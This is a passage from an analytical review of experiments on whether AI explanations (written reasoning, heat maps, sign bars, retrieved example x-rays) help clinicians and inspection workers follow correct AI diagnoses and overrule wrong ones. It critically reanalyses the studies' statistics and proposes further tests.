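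This worry applies to concept explanations. Xu and colleagues found that the text rarely included invented signs, but often cited criteria that the lesion only partly met. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual-looking but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text gave as a reason that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Readers could have confirmed this by checking the photograph. A concept readout of "asymmetry: present" would have been just as defensible and supported the same wrong diagnosis.

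In the other experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each of 12 photographs, choosing from hundreds of diagnoses. Their first answer was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI help raised this by 21.5 points. They gained most from the prediction alone (25.8 points) and least from the written explanation (17.7 points). Zewe (2026), in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best with only a prediction, but the difference between the 25.8-point and 17.7-point gains could be due to chance (p = 0.268).

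When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed with any of the displays. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the AI's mistakes. They may be right, but physicians who are right 11.5% of the time have little accuracy to lose. A physician who would have given a wrong diagnosis anyway can switch to the AI's different wrong diagnosis without changing their score. Detecting this would require counting how often physicians adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

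The study's measure of deference has the same problem. Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they were wrong on every case the AI got wrong. If the AI gets two cases wrong, a physician who ignores it completely and has an 11.5% chance of being right on each case will get both wrong 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) and count as deferential. The measure also makes less skilled people look more deferential than skilled people who are equally willing to follow the AI. This weakens two other findings, that deferential participants were worse at diagnosis to begin with and that medical students deferred more than physicians.

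Written explanations did seem to help the physicians judge when their diagnoses were right. Their confidence correlated more strongly with their accuracy when they had the explanations (0.49) than when they had no AI (0.08). A physician who knows which of her diagnoses are doubtful can order a test or refer the patient, even if the explanation has not led her to the right answer.

### Three ways of writing the reasons

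In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists. They gave the radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI scan. One group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a plain answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis.

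| | AI's first diagnosis right | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points | Wrong diagnoses followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 5.0 | 30.6% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 2.5 | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases in which both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was significant, and it was 7.2 points higher than the gain from the plain answer (p = 0.040).

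In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who read the AI's step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses just as often as those who got the plain answer. The reasoning made them somewhat more willing to follow correct diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that such reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the AI's errors.

Some of their advantage also came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps made it right on 16 of the 20 cases, up from 15. If radiologists follow correct advice about 90% of the time, the extra case could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for whether the advice was correct. However, that advantage was no longer statistically significant when the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. On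 those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the ranked list and 89.6% with the plain answer.

The plain answer averaged 63 words and sometimes paraphrased the case, so the experiment compared shorter explanations with longer ones more than it compared an explanation with no explanation.

The ranked list had the clearest effect on errors, and that effect was harmful. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named diagnoses look like a complete set, so doctors stop thinking of others. But the AI also made more mistakes in this format, on a partly different set of cases, so harder cases may explain some of the difference. A list of concepts might likewise discourage a dermatologist from looking for unlisted signs, but this experiment listed diagnoses rather than signs.

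### Circuit boards and lung lesions

The strongest evidence that explanations can help people catch errors comes from a Siemens factory in Switzerland. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers to inspect 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which had defects such as a missing component. Every worker saw an image of a faultless board for comparison and a quality score from the AI. The only difference between the two randomly assigned groups was that one also saw a heat map of suspected defects.

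| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heat map | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Right answers followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong answers overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

With heat maps, workers followed more of the AI's right answers and overruled more of its wrong ones (p = 0.007 for the wrong ones). Nearly three quarters of them did better than the AI, whose balanced accuracy was 95.6%, and they spent no more time on each board. Few studies of explanations report such a result. However, the published accuracy figures imply that the AI misjudged only about five of the 200 boards, so the heat maps helped workers catch about 0.5 more errors each, on average.

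The two right-hand columns come from a second experiment, in which 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest x-rays. Their accuracy rose too, because they followed the AI more often when it was right. But unlike in the factory, they overruled it less often when it was wrong. Senoner and colleagues do not report whether this drop was significant, and the AI again made only about five errors. Still, their general conclusion, that explanations help experts both follow right answers and overrule wrong ones, matches only the factory results.

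Both groups of radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions, while the AI alone found 71.4%. The heat maps improved the radiologists' accuracy by reducing false alarms. A radiologist who suspects a lesion in a healthy lung may find it easier to accept the AI's "no lesion" if the map shows nothing remarkable at that spot.

### An AI that was never wrong

Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, tested something much closer to a concept explanation. Their 121 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat patients remotely. They decided whether a patient had strep throat, a bacterial infection that may need antibiotics, based on a photograph of the throat and a list of symptoms.

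Each participant first judged four patients using the Centor score, a standard checklist of symptoms, and then four others using an AI's diagnosis. One group also saw the AI's general performance figures. A second saw bars showing how far four signs, such as pus and enlarged tonsils, counted for or against strep. A third saw four example photographs, two with the AI's diagnosis and two with the opposite one.

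| | Centor score | AI with performance figures | AI with signs | AI with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strep cases recognised | 10% | 62% | 60% | 62% |
| Other cases correctly ruled out | 75% | 77% | 65% | 90% |
| Agreement with the advice | 42% | 69% | 63% | 76% |
| Trust, 1 to 7 | 4.95 | 4.65 | 4.62 | 4.82 |
| Patients without strep sent for a test | 30% | 45% | 51% | 40% |

The title credits explainable AI with the improvement, but participants recognised just as many strep cases when they saw only performance figures, which give no reasons for an individual diagnosis. The AI's answer probably produced most of the gain. The Centor score was also a weak baseline, because it put the chance of strep at only 11–17% for the patients who had it. A clinician who relied on it alone would have answered "no strep" every time.

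The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves and made all of them correct, so any disagreement with the AI was a mistake. The group that saw named signs disagreed most often, and significantly more often than the group that saw examples (p = 0.004). Participants trusted the AI with signs less than they trusted the Centor score, but about as much as the AI with performance figures, so the signs themselves may not have lowered their trust.

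The bars could show evidence against the AI's answer as well as for it, which may have made participants more hesitant. This hesitation might have been useful if the AI had sometimes been wrong, but the experiment can't show whether participants would have doubted wrong answers more than right ones.

### Why some errors are easier to catch

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, also found that explanations and displays of uncertainty had good and bad effects. Expertise accounts for some of this. In Zewe's article, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. The experiment with boxes and typical x-rays offers some support for this. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated right advice 1.23 points more useful than wrong advice, while other physicians rated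 it only 0.39 points more useful.

Yet expertise did not protect people from being misled by the ranked lists, and people without expertise could benefit from heat maps. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the circuit-board task with online workers who had no factory experience, heat maps improved their performance by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 for factory workers.

These results seem to depend more on how easily people can check an explanation. A worker who sees a highlighted spot on a circuit board can compare it with the same spot on the faultless board and see whether a component is missing. A radiologist who sees a highlighted shadow has no reference image showing what the patient's lungs would look like without disease, so they still have to decide whether the shadow is a lesion, which was the original task.

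But an explanation that is easy to check can be true even when the answer is wrong. The lopsided mole really was lopsided, and some of the x-ray explanations described real signs of the wrong disease. Checking explanations helps people notice wrong answers only to the extent that explanations of wrong answers fail the check more often than those of right answers.

Even if explanations are convincing more often when an AI is right than when it is wrong, the difference may be too small to change a doctor's decision. Suppose an AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor finds its explanation convincing in 90% of the cases where it is right and 70% of those where it is wrong. The doctor then sees 72 convincing explanations of right answers and 14 of wrong ones. When the explanation is convincing, the AI is right 84% of the time (72 / 86), barely more than the original 80%. When it is unconvincing,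 the AI is right in eight cases and wrong in six, or 57% of the time. A doctor who would be right less often than that in these cases would still do better to follow the AI.

If only 20% of the explanations for wrong answers were convincing, 16 of them would be unconvincing, and there would still be eight unconvincing explanations for right answers. The AI would then be wrong in two out of three cases where the explanation was unconvincing. The circuit-board heat maps may have worked roughly like this.

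The AI's error rate does not explain who notices its errors. Workers caught nearly all the errors of an AI that was wrong on about 2.5% of the boards, while radiologists missed about half the errors of one that was wrong on 10% of the x-rays. However, the error rate determines whether a persuasive explanation helps on average, as in the introduction's example of 100 cases. Heat maps raised the share of right answers that radiologists followed by 9.7 percentage points and lowered the share of wrong answers they overruled by 6.9 points. At those rates, heat maps would increase the number of correct decisions whenever the AI was right more than about 42% of the time.

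### Remedies that researchers have tested

Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, tried to give doctors something better to check. Their method, 2-factor retrieval, works in three steps:

1. The AI suggests a diagnosis for a chest x-ray.
2. The program retrieves four x-rays for which physicians have confirmed that diagnosis.
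3. The doctor compares them with the patient's x-ray and decides whether they show the same disease.

The four x-rays remind the doctor what the suggested disease looks like, and the doctor makes the comparison. They aren't presented as showing how the network reached its answer, so they can't misrepresent its reasoning.

In the test, 69 physicians, including 25 radiologists, each diagnosed 12 x-rays, three with each of four kinds of support. The AI was right on two thirds of the x-rays overall.

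| Physicians' accuracy | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| AI's diagnosis | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and confirmed x-rays | 69% | 27% |

The confirmed x-rays did not help physicians reject wrong diagnoses. The 70% overall accuracy that Solomon and colleagues report for their method covers only the cases in which the AI was right. Across all cases, accuracy averaged about 55% with the confirmed x-rays and 52% with the diagnosis alone, and each figure in the table is uncertain by at least 12 points either way.

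They also report that physicians with low confidence were right about 30% of the time with the confirmed x-rays, compared with 15% with the diagnosis alone. The x-rays could help doctors who are unsure what a disease looks like. But physicians rated their confidence after seeing the support, so the low-confidence answers may have come from different kinds of cases with each display.

One possible weakness is that all four x-rays show the disease the AI suggested. If the suggestion is wrong, the doctor has to notice a mismatch without seeing what the right disease looks like. The similar images in the experiment by Xu and colleagues had the same limitation, and wrong predictions reduced accuracy more for lay people who saw those images than for those who saw only the prediction. The examples in the strep experiment included both diagnoses, and the group that saw them was the best at ruling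 out strep. However, the AI in that experiment was never wrong, so it remains to be tested whether contrasting examples help people notice errors.

Another remedy is to make people decide before they see the AI's answer. Xu and colleagues recommend this because more participants counted as deferential when the AI's answer came first. Among physicians given written explanations, the share was 19 percentage points higher. But final accuracy was about the same in both orders. The comparison is also harder to interpret because participants who saw the AI's answer first made their final decision after the program had hidden it. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses when they came early but hardly helped when they came late. Committing to a diagnosis first may protect doctors from wrong advice but also make them slower to accept correct advice.

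Kayser and colleagues found that people relied too much on the AI when it gave text explanations alone, and that adding a heat map reduced this. The nearest equivalent for a concept explanation is to mark where each sign is, as the DKFZ display did. But when the sign is there and the diagnosis is still wrong, the doctor needs to see the evidence against the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues suggest showing conflicting features when a clinician disagrees with the AI, but they have not tested this. Researchers could test it by showing some doctors only the signs that support the AI's diagnosis and others the signs for and against it, and including enough wrong diagnoses to compare how many each group rejects.
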